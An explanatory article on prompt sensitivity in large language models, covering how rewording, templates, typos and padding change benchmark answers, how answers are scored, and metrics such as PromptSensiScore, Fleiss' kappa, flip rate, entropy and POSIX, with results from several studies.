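# Prompt sensitivity of large language models: rewording single questions, its effect on evaluation, and whether confidence predicts robustness

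## What prompt sensitivity is and how models are tested

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model to change its answer when the wording of a question changes but its meaning does not. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue any text it receives, and the text a user supplies is the prompt. People phrase the same request differently, so prompt sensitivity matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers. It also matters to researchers who rank models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

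ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, includes the question "Which describes the composition of carbohydrates?" Its four options are phospholipids built from lipids (A), polymers built from monomers (B), polypeptides built from amino acids (C) and polysaccharides built from saccharides (D). The answer key gives D. A tester can put the question to a model in several forms, for example:

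- the question, the options on separate lines, and then the word "Answer:"
- the words "Could you provide a response to the following question:", then the question and the options
- the words "Please answer the following question:", then the question, the options and a closing request to reply with A, B, C or D

All three forms come from *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Given the last form, InternLM2-7B-Chat, a small model of that period, chose B. Suppose, for illustration, that it chose D when given the first form. It would then appear to know what carbohydrates are made of on one test but not on the other, although the question was the same.

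An instance is one question or request in a test set, however it is worded. A prompt variant is one wording or layout of an instance that keeps its meaning and correct answer. A prompt template is the fixed text that a tester wraps around every question in a test set, such as "Please answer the following question:". A model whose answers stay consistent across prompt variants has high prompt robustness, the opposite of prompt sensitivity.

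### How a model arrives at an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe the steps. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. From the list at the last position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

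p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary.

A hypothetical example shows how rewording a prompt can change a model's answer. Suppose one version of the prompt produces logits of 2.0 for option A, 3.0 for B, 0.5 for C and 3.2 for D. A softmax over these four logits gives D a probability of 46% and B 37%. If a second version raises B's logit to 3.5 and leaves the others unchanged, B rises to 50%, D falls to 37%, and the answer changes from D to B. If D's logit had started at 6, the same increase in B's logit would not have changed the answer.

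The decoding method determines how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt yields the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling). A tester who samples can get two answers from one unchanged prompt and mistake chance for an effect of wording. This is a good reason to decode greedily, as Zhuo and colleagues did. In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) compared the two methods and found more sensitivity under top-k sampling. They inferred that the competing labels have nearly equal probabilities on highly sensitive inputs. Their method altered parts of the input without holding its meaning fixed, so it measured something broader than prompt sensitivity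 as defined above.

Prompts often contain more than the question. A few-shot prompt includes solved examples before the question to show the model the task and the expected form of the answer; a zero-shot prompt has none. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from an instruction, one or more solved examples and the question, with the examples and question in the same layout. They varied the layout but kept the choice and order of the examples fixed, because these can also affect a model's answers.

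### Three ways to mark an answer

Log-likelihood scoring uses the probability that the model gives to each option, not a written answer, and marks the question correct if the right option ranks highest. In extraction by fixed rules, a program searches the model's written answer for a pattern, such as a letter after the word "Answer", and compares what it finds with the answer key. The newer method uses an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer is correct. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave their judge the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

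These methods can score the same response differently. Another ARC-Challenge question in *ProSA* asks for which purpose a physical model would be least helpful, and the key is D, displaying data. Under a template that did not specify the form of the reply, InternLM2-7B-Chat answered in prose. Its first sentence was "A physical model would be least helpful for the purpose of displaying data", and it never gave a letter. A rule that looks for the first standalone capital letter would take the opening "A" as the model's choice and mark a correct answer wrong. A competent judge would accept the answer. Log-likelihood scoring would not use the sentence and could mark the model right or wrong.

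Better rules reduce such mistakes. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that simplify expressions and test whether two are equivalent. Still, the marking method affects how sensitive a model appears. Sclar and colleagues changed one element of a layout at a time. When they checked whether the output began with the expected answer, 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least five percentage points, compared with 11% when they ranked the options by probability.

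### What testers change

Studies of prompt sensitivity test quite different kinds of changes to prompts, and a result about one kind may not apply to another.

- A paraphrase rewrites the question itself. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a model reorder clauses, substitute synonyms or adopt a tone such as formal or casual. They discarded rewrites that shared too many words with the original.
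- A template change leaves the question alone and alters the text around it. The twelve templates that Hua and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions differ in the instruction, in how they ask for a response and in whether letters or numbers label the options.
- A format change is narrower still and touches only layout: colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters, the style of numbering.
- Typos and spacing errors imitate careless typing. Liu and Chu inserted, dropped, swapped or replaced letters, drawing any new letter from neighbouring keys. As a separate category they added or removed spaces, flipped capitals and inserted stray punctuation.
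- Added persona or emotional text gives the model a role or a tone. One template in *ProSA* begins "You are a very helpful AI assistant." Zhuo and colleagues also list a style they name "emotional support", which in their ARC-Challenge templates seems to mean little more than polite phrasing.

Liu and Chu compared how much some of these changes shift a model's internal representation of the prompt. On a set of open-ended instructions, typos shifted it most, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, then paraphrases. Their explanation is that a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a paraphrase that swaps a few words leaves most tokens intact. They tested small models, with at most about four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A large internal shift also does not always produce a different answer.

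### When two wordings mean the same

A change preserves meaning if the new wording asks for the same thing and has the same correct answer. Most layout changes clearly meet this standard. Sclar and colleagues wrote a formal grammar of layouts and counted two layouts as equivalent only if they had the same structure and the same field names, so replacing a field name with a synonym was not allowed.

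It is harder to judge whether a reworded question keeps the same meaning. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of templates in which one asks the model to create a "word" that excludes a given letter and the other asks for a "term". An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, was 96% accurate with "word" and 58% accurate with "term". However, a term can be a phrase, so a strict reader might not accept that the requests are identical. The closing line "reply A, B, C or D" raises a similar doubt because it leaves the correct option unchanged but adds a requirement about the form of the reply.

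People who check paraphrases have the same difficulty. Mizrahi and colleagues generated about 5,000 paraphrased instructions with a language model and had an annotator check them all. The annotator accepted 90% for LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple word tasks, and 84% for the harder BIG-bench Hard. A second annotator checked a sample of 375 and agreed with the first on 95% of the LMENTRY cases and 92% of the BIG-bench Hard cases. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.77 for LMENTRY and 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard. The BIG-bench Hard figure is only moderate, but kappa tends to be low when nearly all items belong to one class, and here most of the paraphrases were valid.

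More recent studies use models for much of the checking. Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if an LLM judge found that it asked for the same information and a second program found that each version logically followed from the other. Five human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this filter in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, required two judges from different developers to approve each rewrite on four criteria, including equal meaning and natural English. Of 285 rewrites, 262 passed. Strict filters make it less likely that a changed answer reflects a change in the question's meaning, but they also remove some of the untidy phrasing that real users produce. Faghih and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

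### From average scores to single instances

The early studies compared a model's average score under one template with its average under another. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 tasks. With only ten layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. On one task, adding a space after the double colons in "Passage::" and "Answer::" raised accuracy from 8% to 64%. In January 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested reworded instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, scoring about 6.5 million responses. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" raised the average accuracy of Flan-T5-XL by 46 points but lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large by 28, so neither wording was better for both models.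 Both groups concluded that a score from a single template is weak evidence of how models compare, and called for results from many templates.

An average score can hide changes in individual answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly under each of two templates, it may have given identical answers, or twenty questions may have switched between right and wrong, ten in each direction. Zhuo and colleagues raised this objection in October 2024 and introduced PromptSensiScore, a metric that compares scores between prompt variants of the same instance. Lu and colleagues had already computed a sensitivity value for each input. Later evidence supports measuring single instances. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) examined four models and traced 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between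 phrasing and example. A template that helps with one question often hurts with another, and these effects largely cancel out in a benchmark average.

### Three views of the cause

Faghih and colleagues attribute the instability to the models. They say a model often has the knowledge to answer a question but retrieves it only under some wordings, even when testers control for differences in meaning and randomness in decoding.

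Hua and colleagues argue that scoring methods create much of the reported sensitivity. Log-likelihood scoring and rigid matching rules mark some correct answers as wrong when a new prompt template changes the form of those answers, so the model looks less stable than it is.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that sensitivity reflects low confidence, with a model more likely to keep its answer across prompt variants when it gives that answer a high probability. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) provides some support for this view. It reports that a model's margin on the original prompt, which is the lead of its top answer over the runner-up, helps predict which rewrites will make it fail.

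## Measuring sensitivity one question at a time

Testing the three views requires a measure that works on single questions. Researchers still use one such metric, PromptSensiScore (PSS), from Zhuo and colleagues. Liu and Chu applied it to small models in April 2026, using the same twelve prompt templates.

### How PSS works

For one instance, a tester takes every pair of prompt variants, finds the absolute difference between the two scores and averages over the pairs. If Y_i is the score under variant i and there are n variants, then

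S = Σ |Y_i − Y_j| / (n(n − 1)/2)

where the sum counts each pair once. PSS is the average of S over all instances in the test set. Where an answer key exists, Y is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended requests, Y is a quality score between 0 and 1 from an LLM judge.

When answers are marked right or wrong, S is the share of pairs in which the model is right under one wording and wrong under the other. Zhuo and colleagues give examples with twelve wordings, which form 66 pairs. If the model is right under eleven wordings and wrong under one, the wrong answer pairs with each of the eleven right ones, so S = 11/66 = 0.17. If it is right under nine and wrong under three, 9 × 3 = 27 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so S = 27/66 = 0.41.

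In general, k correct responses out of n give k(n − k) mixed pairs, so

S = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

S is highest when half the variants succeed. If six out of twelve succeed, it is 36/66, or about 0.55. With only two variants, S must be either 0 or 1, so the score for a single question gives little information until the tester has tried several wordings.

The variants in a test are a small sample of the ways people might phrase a question. If the model is right under a share p of all those wordings, the probability that exactly one of two random wordings gets a correct answer is 2p(1 − p). If the tester's variants are random draws, S is an unbiased estimate of that probability for any n of two or more. A PSS of 0.15 therefore means that, for a random question and two random wordings, there is a 15% chance that exactly one of them gets a correct answer.

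Zhuo and colleagues wrote the ProSA templates by hand rather than sampling them at random, with three in each of four styles: simple input, role play, emotional support and output requirement. The ProSA scores describe sensitivity to those styles, and another set of templates could give different values.

### The effect of accuracy on PSS

Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a PSS below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness, though they say some uses, such as coding assistants, may need more robustness. This threshold can mislead because PSS depends on accuracy. A model that is always wrong scores 0, the same as a model that is always right. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions, Faghih and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.0% for the small model Qwen-3 0.6B, both on the original questions and across paraphrases. Its PSS would be about 0 even if it gave a different wrong answer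 every time.

Let A be the average accuracy over all questions and variants. For a given A, PSS is highest when every question has the same success rate. With many variants, that maximum is 2A(1 − A), which is 0.50 at 50% accuracy and 0.32 at 80%. At 96% or 4% accuracy, PSS cannot exceed 0.08 even with only twelve variants, so any model with either accuracy passes the 0.1 test.

Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters, corrects for this. Treat each prompt variant as a rater and the correctness of the resulting answer as its rating. Two variants agree on a random question with probability 1 − PSS. If correctness under one wording had no connection with correctness under another, they would still agree with probability A² + (1 − A)², which equals 1 − 2A(1 − A). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

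kappa = 1 − PSS / (2A(1 − A))

Kappa is 1 when no question changes between right and wrong across wordings, and 0 when success under one wording doesn't help predict success under another.

The closest precedent comes from social science. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) treated prompt variants as raters of tweets, news articles and survey answers, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is closely related to Fleiss' kappa. They also abbreviate their measure, the Prompt Stability Score, to PSS, and in their version a high value means that the model is stable.

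Zhuo and colleagues published PSS and accuracy for five models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They did not calculate kappa, so the last column below comes from applying the formula above to their figures.

| Model | PSS | Average accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 0.07 | 70.83% | 0.83 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.10 | 54.73% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.15 | 57.88% | 0.69 |
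| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.14 | 76.37% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 79.78% | 0.54 |

All five models are from 2024 and out of date, but the table shows why the correction matters. GPT-4o and Qwen1.5-72B have the same PSS, but GPT-4o was right much more often, which left less room for disagreement. It reached nearly half of the possible disagreement, while Qwen1.5-72B reached less than a third. Rounding in the published PSS values could move each kappa by about 0.02. With 164 problems, the standard error of each PSS is also at most about 0.02, so the difference between 0.14 and 0.15 is too small to be meaningful, while the difference between 0.07 and 0.15 is probably real.

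The most accurate model in the table was also the least consistent. Zhuo and colleagues looked at individual problems to find out why. Both GPT-4o and Llama3-70B answered their easier problems correctly under all twelve templates. On its harder problems, Llama3-70B tended to fail whatever the template, whereas GPT-4o often succeeded under some templates and failed under others. Zhuo and colleagues describe this as a choice between "unstable geniuses" and "stable mediocrities". A programmer who can run the code and try again would surely prefer the occasional success. Neither PSS nor kappa rewards such successes, so neither measures how useful a model is.

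When accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, kappa can make rare disagreements look like a serious problem. If a model is right 98% of the time and has a PSS of 0.02, only one pair of wordings in 50 disagrees, yet kappa is 0.49 because chance alone would produce disagreement in only one pair in 25. Both measures also depend on the choice of questions. Adding both trivial and impossible questions lowers PSS and raises kappa, even though the model treats the original questions exactly as before. It is safest to report PSS, kappa and accuracy together, and to compare models only on the same questions and variants.

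### Splitting the variance

A related approach divides the variation in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the wordings. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, record whether the model is right on each question under each variant and split the variance of these ones and zeros:

total variance = item part + prompt part

The item part is the variance of the success rate across questions. It is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The prompt part is the variance within each question, averaged over all questions. Romanou and colleagues define a brittleness score as the prompt part divided by the total, and found that it reached about half for many open-weight models.

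This is PSS in another form. For a question with k correct responses out of n, the variance within the question is (k/n)(1 − k/n). Comparing that with the short formula for S gives

PSS = 2n/(n − 1) × prompt part

For nine correct out of twelve, the variance is 0.1875, and multiplying it by 24/11 gives 0.41 again. Since the total variance is A(1 − A), brittleness on a single benchmark can also be calculated from kappa, as (1 − kappa) × (n − 1)/n. By this formula, wording accounts for about 43% of the variance in GPT-4o's HumanEval results and about 16% in Llama3-70B's.

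The factor (n − 1)/n matters when there are few variants. If a model's answers are randomly right or wrong with equal probability, its brittleness score averages about 0.92 with twelve variants but only about 0.5 with two, because two answers are often both right or both wrong by chance, which makes the question look consistently easy or hard. Kappa is about 0 in both cases. Brittleness scores from tests with different numbers of variants are therefore not directly comparable. Romanou and colleagues also add up the variances over several benchmarks before dividing, which gives the most weight to benchmarks with accuracy near 50%.

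All these measures can mistake chance for an effect of wording, because even greedy decoding may give different answers to the same prompt. Barrie and colleagues attribute this to the hardware and software that run the model, where parallel processing and low-precision arithmetic introduce small numerical differences. These can change the answer when the model's top options are nearly tied. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat the part of the variation they attribute to the prompt as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

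Running every prompt at least twice makes it possible to separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. The tester measures how often two runs of the same prompt differ in correctness and subtracts that rate from PSS. The result is twice the variance, across wordings, of the model's probability of being right. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly under every wording. Wording then has no effect, but the expected PSS is 0.5, which looks like extreme sensitivity. Two runs of an unchanged prompt also differ in correctness half the time, so the subtraction gives 0. Barrie and colleagues make a similar check by running one fixed prompt 30 times and reporting agreement between runs separately from agreement between wordings.

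### Why a steady average can hide unstable answers

Suppose a model has a PSS of 0.15 on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and a tester runs it with two templates. About 150 questions will change between right and wrong. If the changes are independent and each is as likely to be a gain as a loss, the net change in correct answers is like the difference between heads and tails in 150 coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of the square root of 150, or about 12. The two accuracy scores will usually differ by no more than one or two percentage points, even though 15% of the individual results have changed.

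The same reasoning gives a formula for the accuracy under one randomly chosen template. Each question contributes a variance of p(1 − p), which averages PSS/2 over the test set. For N independent questions, the variance of the average is smaller by a factor of N, so

standard deviation of accuracy ≈ √(PSS / (2N))

With a PSS of 0.15, this is 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 2.1 points for the 164 problems in HumanEval. A larger benchmark makes the average steadier, but it doesn't make any single answer more reliable.

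Faghih and colleagues found this pattern in real data. GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% of the original questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy was about half a percentage point higher when they scored each question by its most frequent result across all wordings. Yet the result for the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the most frequent result on 16.5% of the questions, and 30.8% of the questions had at least two different results.

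They also report separately how often paraphrasing turns a right answer wrong and how often it turns a wrong answer right. These rates can differ greatly without changing average accuracy. For example, if a model starts at 80% accuracy, losing 5% of its correct answers lowers accuracy by four points, and correcting 20% of its wrong answers raises it by the same amount.

The formula assumes that each question is affected independently, which is often false. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) uses the same calculation for the noise that arises when a model answers the same questions repeatedly, and explains that it holds only if the random influence acts on each question separately. A prompt template acts on all the questions at once, so if it confuses the model or leads it to reply in a form the marking program cannot read, many scores change in the same direction. In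 the experiments of Sclar and colleagues, the extra space raised a model's accuracy from 8% to 64%, so it must have turned at least 56% of the questions from wrong to right, which independent changes would not do on a test of reasonable size.

The formula is still useful as a baseline. If accuracy varies between templates by about as much as the formula predicts, the templates probably affect different questions in different ways. If it varies far more, some template has a general effect, and the tester should read the responses to find out what it is. Independence is more plausible when each question has its own paraphrases, as in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

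The 0.9 points also leave out the noise from the choice of questions. Wang adds the variance from this choice to the variance from wording. At an accuracy of 80%, a PSS of 0.15 and 1,000 questions, the choice of questions contributes about another 0.9 points, for a total of about 1.3. Running more templates reduces only the noise from wording.

### Measures that compare the answers themselves

PSS measures only whether answers are right. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, object that measures based on accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer to every wording. The first has, in effect, a stable false belief, while the second is guessing. Comparing the answers with each other shows this difference and doesn't require an answer key.

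Flip rate is the simplest such measure. It is the share of prompt variants whose answer differs from the answer to a base prompt:

flip rate = (number of variants with a different answer) / (number of variants compared)

The result depends heavily on the base. In the ProSA example, eleven of the twelve prompts succeed and one fails. If the tester counts changes in correctness from a base prompt that succeeded, only one of the other eleven differs, and the rate is 1/11. If the base is the prompt that failed, all the others differ, and the rate is 100%. The average over all twelve possible bases is 0.17, which equals S. PSS is therefore a flip rate in correctness averaged over all possible base prompts. A fixed base makes sense when one wording has a special status, such as the published text of a benchmark or the prompt in a company's product.

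Some researchers use a stricter definition and count a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer. The share of flipped questions then rises with the number of paraphrases. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, reports that 12.4% of questions flipped for MedGemma-4B on a set of chest X-rays with three paraphrases per question. The share of individual paraphrases that changed the answer was 4.8%, and it did not change with the number of paraphrases.

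The same caution applies to two measures from Faghih and colleagues: the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one wording, and the share that it gets right under all of them. If a model gets a question right under 95% of wordings, it has an 86% chance of getting it right under all of three random wordings, but only a 54% chance under all of twelve. The expected value of S is 0.095 with either number of wordings. The share right under all wordings is appropriate when a single failure is unacceptable, but two such shares are comparable only if they use the same number of wordings.

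Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, take the spread of answers into account. They work with classification tasks, in which a model must choose one of C labels. For each input, they average the model's label probabilities over all rephrasings of the prompt, which gives a probability p_y for each label y. Their sensitivity is the entropy of this distribution, divided by its largest possible value:

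sensitivity = −Σ p_y ln p_y / ln C

It is 0 if every rephrasing leads to the same label and 1 if all labels are equally frequent.

The table below compares three measures on invented answers to one four-option question, asked in twelve wordings. The correct answer is D. The flip rate is how often an answer differs from the base prompt's answer, even if both are wrong, averaged over using each of the twelve wordings as the base prompt.

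| Answers under twelve wordings | S (the question's share in PSS) | Flip rate | Sensitivity (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D twelve times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B twelve times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D nine times, B three times | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| D nine times, A, B and C once each | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| A, B and C four times each | 0 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The last row is the case Chatterjee and colleagues worry about. The model has no settled answer, yet S is 0 because it is never right. Only accuracy can separate the first row from the second; none of the three measures does.

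Entropy has drawbacks too. Because it is divided by ln C, the same behaviour scores differently on tasks with different numbers of labels. A model that splits its answers evenly between two labels scores 1 with two possible labels, 0.50 with four and 0.26 with fourteen. Replies in the wrong form can also inflate the score. Errica and colleagues put invalid replies into an extra class, so a rephrasing that only breaks the format counts as a change of answer. When Barrie and colleagues removed replies that broke the required format, agreement between prompts rose sharply on a task of sorting survey answers by political issue. The same filter made little difference on a task of predicting votes from sparse profiles, which suggests that the disagreement there came from the task itself.

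Errica and colleagues pair sensitivity with a second measure, consistency, which compares two inputs that belong to the same true class. If p and q are their label distributions, averaged over rephrasings as before, then

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p_y − q_y|

and the score for a class is the average over its pairs of inputs. Suppose the model labels one question about a person "person" under 75% of rephrasings and "entity" under 25%, and does the reverse for another question about a person. Their consistency is 0.5. The purpose is diagnostic. If sensitivity and consistency are both high, Errica and colleagues infer that the rephrasings cause similar mistakes throughout the class, and they advise work on the prompt. If consistency is low, the model may be at fault.

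That inference is weaker than it looks because averaging over rephrasings discards the record of which rephrasing produced which label. Two inputs can have a consistency of 1 even though different rephrasings change their labels. Consistency also requires true labels and meaningful classes, such as questions about people, rather than multiple-choice questions whose answer happens to be D. And when sensitivity is near 0, consistency mostly reflects accuracy, as Errica and colleagues acknowledge. When Llama-3-70B sorted scientific texts into seven fields, its sensitivity was only 0.043, but its consistency was 0.479. It gave many texts the wrong label, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.627, and rarely changed those labels when the prompt was reworded. Errica and colleagues expect consistency to be most informative when sensitivity is about 0.1 or more.

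### Measures that use probabilities

An answer can stay the same while the model's probability for it falls. POSIX, the index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, picks up such changes. The tester collects the response y_j that the model gives to each prompt variant x_j, then calculates how probable that response would have been under every other variant x_i. For n variants, the index for one instance is

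ψ = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) × |ln( P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) )|

where L_j is the number of tokens in y_j. POSIX is the average of ψ over all instances. Dividing by L_j keeps long responses from dominating, since the probability of a text shrinks with every token. Chatterjee and colleagues designed the index to rise with four things: the number of different responses, the evenness of their distribution, the difference in their meaning, and the variation in probability when the response stays the same.

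The hypothetical logits from the carbohydrate question show how ψ works. Under the first wording, the model chooses D, whose probability is 45.7% there and 36.8% under the second wording. Under the second, it chooses B, whose probability is 49.7% there and 37.4% under the first. The two log ratios are about 0.22 and 0.28, so ψ, their average, is 0.25. In the version where D starts with a logit of 6, the model chooses D under both wordings, and D's probability falls from 93.3% to 90.5%. PSS and flip rate are both 0, but ψ is 0.03.

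Chatterjee and colleagues designed POSIX not to measure correctness, so it needs to be reported alongside accuracy. It has no upper limit and no threshold above which a user would notice a difference. It also depends on the form of an answer. If one template leads a model to reply "D" and another to reply with a full sentence, each reply may be improbable under the other template even though both state the same choice. Chatterjee and colleagues concede that responses with the same meaning can have very different probabilities. This is a serious flaw for anyone who suspects that format changes account for much of the reported sensitivity. Dividing by length, in contrast, understates sensitivity in long responses when a single token states the answer and only its probability changes, because the other tokens dilute the effect. Finally, computing POSIX requires the probability of a response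 under a prompt that did not produce it, which usually means running an open-weight model.

Liu and Chu avoid the problem of varying responses by following one fixed token, the correct answer, and measuring how much its log-probability differs between two prompts. They derive an approximate upper limit for this difference, equal to the distance between the model's internal representations of the two prompts multiplied by how steeply the log-probability changes with the representation. The limit correlates strongly with PSS, so the two measures seem to capture something in common, at least in the small models tested. They are not interchangeable, because a fall in the probability of the correct answer changes the model's choice only if another answer overtakes it, and that depends on how far ahead the correct answer started.

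## The case that models themselves are sensitive to wording

A student, a hurried office worker and someone writing in a second language might phrase one question in ways that any human expert would treat as identical, and none of them can tell in advance which phrasing suits a model. If the answer depends on the phrasing, the model is failing at part of its job, which is to respond to what a question means. Faghih and colleagues state this as a rule. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, and T is any rewriting that preserves meaning, a reliable model should satisfy

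f(x) = f(T(x))

They also raise a question of fairness. A model that breaks this rule works best for people whose phrasing suits it, which may depend on their dialect, culture or fluency.

A model that answers one wording of a question correctly seems to know the answer, so its failures on other wordings are hard to attribute to ignorance. This reasoning is strongest for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. On a four-option question, a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

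To show that a model itself is sensitive to wording, a tester has to keep the question's meaning fixed, mark the answers correctly and rule out chance. Tests since 2024 have done this with varying success.

### Steady on one task, unstable on another

In October 2024, Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models from the Llama3, Qwen1.5, InternLM2 and Mistral families on ARC-Challenge, MATH, HumanEval and CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Each model answered every question under each of the twelve handwritten templates, with greedy decoding. The MATH prompts included four solved examples, and the others had none. Because equivalent mathematical answers can be written differently, the researchers used Llama3-70B-Instruct to help compare MATH responses with the answer key.

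On the three easier benchmarks, PSS fell roughly in a straight line as accuracy rose. On MATH, all eight models did poorly and were also somewhat unstable. PSS itself depends on accuracy, which is part of why better models seem steadier on the easier benchmarks.

A model's sensitivity to wording can vary by task. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was robust on CommonsenseQA but had the highest PSS of all the models on MATH. Results from one benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle rewording on another.

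### Which changes do the most harm

Researchers at Meta have since run a much broader test. In the October 2026 version of their study, Romanou and colleagues made fifteen kinds of changes, which fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits introduce typos, delete common words such as "of", split or merge words, or add extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
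- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything the writer likes.

They applied these changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC, TruthfulQA, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), MathQA (mathematical word problems), LogiQA (logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested six open models and two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which many testers choose to save computation.

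A change counted as preserving meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained the information needed to reach it. GPT-5, this time as a judge, checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level edits and found five failures. In one type of failure, an edit broke up a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. They also rated the paraphrases, giving them 4 or 5 out of 5 about 98% of the time.

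These checks show that people could still answer the questions, but not that the questions were equally easy to read. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting typos, far more than most people make.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change in each group, when the prompt had no few-shot examples. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

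| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
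| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score, and the commercial models did no better than the open ones. These results are worst cases, however. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 3.2 points across all six word-level edits. Its largest loss, 6.5 points, came from runs of extra spaces, while typos lowered its score by 4.3. The loss from extra spaces is hard to attribute to lost meaning, since the spaces leave every letter in place.

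Paraphrases hurt every model except GPT-5 far less than typos did, and both Llama 3.1 models improved under all three kinds of paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewriting may make questions easier by standardising the language, or that models may do better on text written by models. Neither explanation fits GPT-5 well, because its score fell by 4.6 to 5.7 points on paraphrases by GPT-4o, an older model from the same company.

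Oddly, spaces around punctuation also lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points and a persona lowered it by 4.0, although these changes have little in common, while padding left the score within a point of the original. The paraphrase loss varied greatly between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% interval for the largest paraphrase loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. This one result is not enough to conclude that newer models handle paraphrases badly.

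Some of the largest losses probably reflect how the models formatted their answers. Models had to put their chosen letter inside a tag, and a program read only what was in the tag. When the prompt included few-shot examples and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7%. Random guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no answer the program could read. Failing to follow a formatting instruction is still a fault, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the question.

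A comparison between studies raises a similar doubt. Romanou and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B answered only 65% of unaltered questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and that padding reduced this to 20%. Faghih and colleagues measured 94% for the same model on a large sample of the same benchmark. The 29-point gap must come from the prompts, the settings or the marking, which may also have affected the results with padding.

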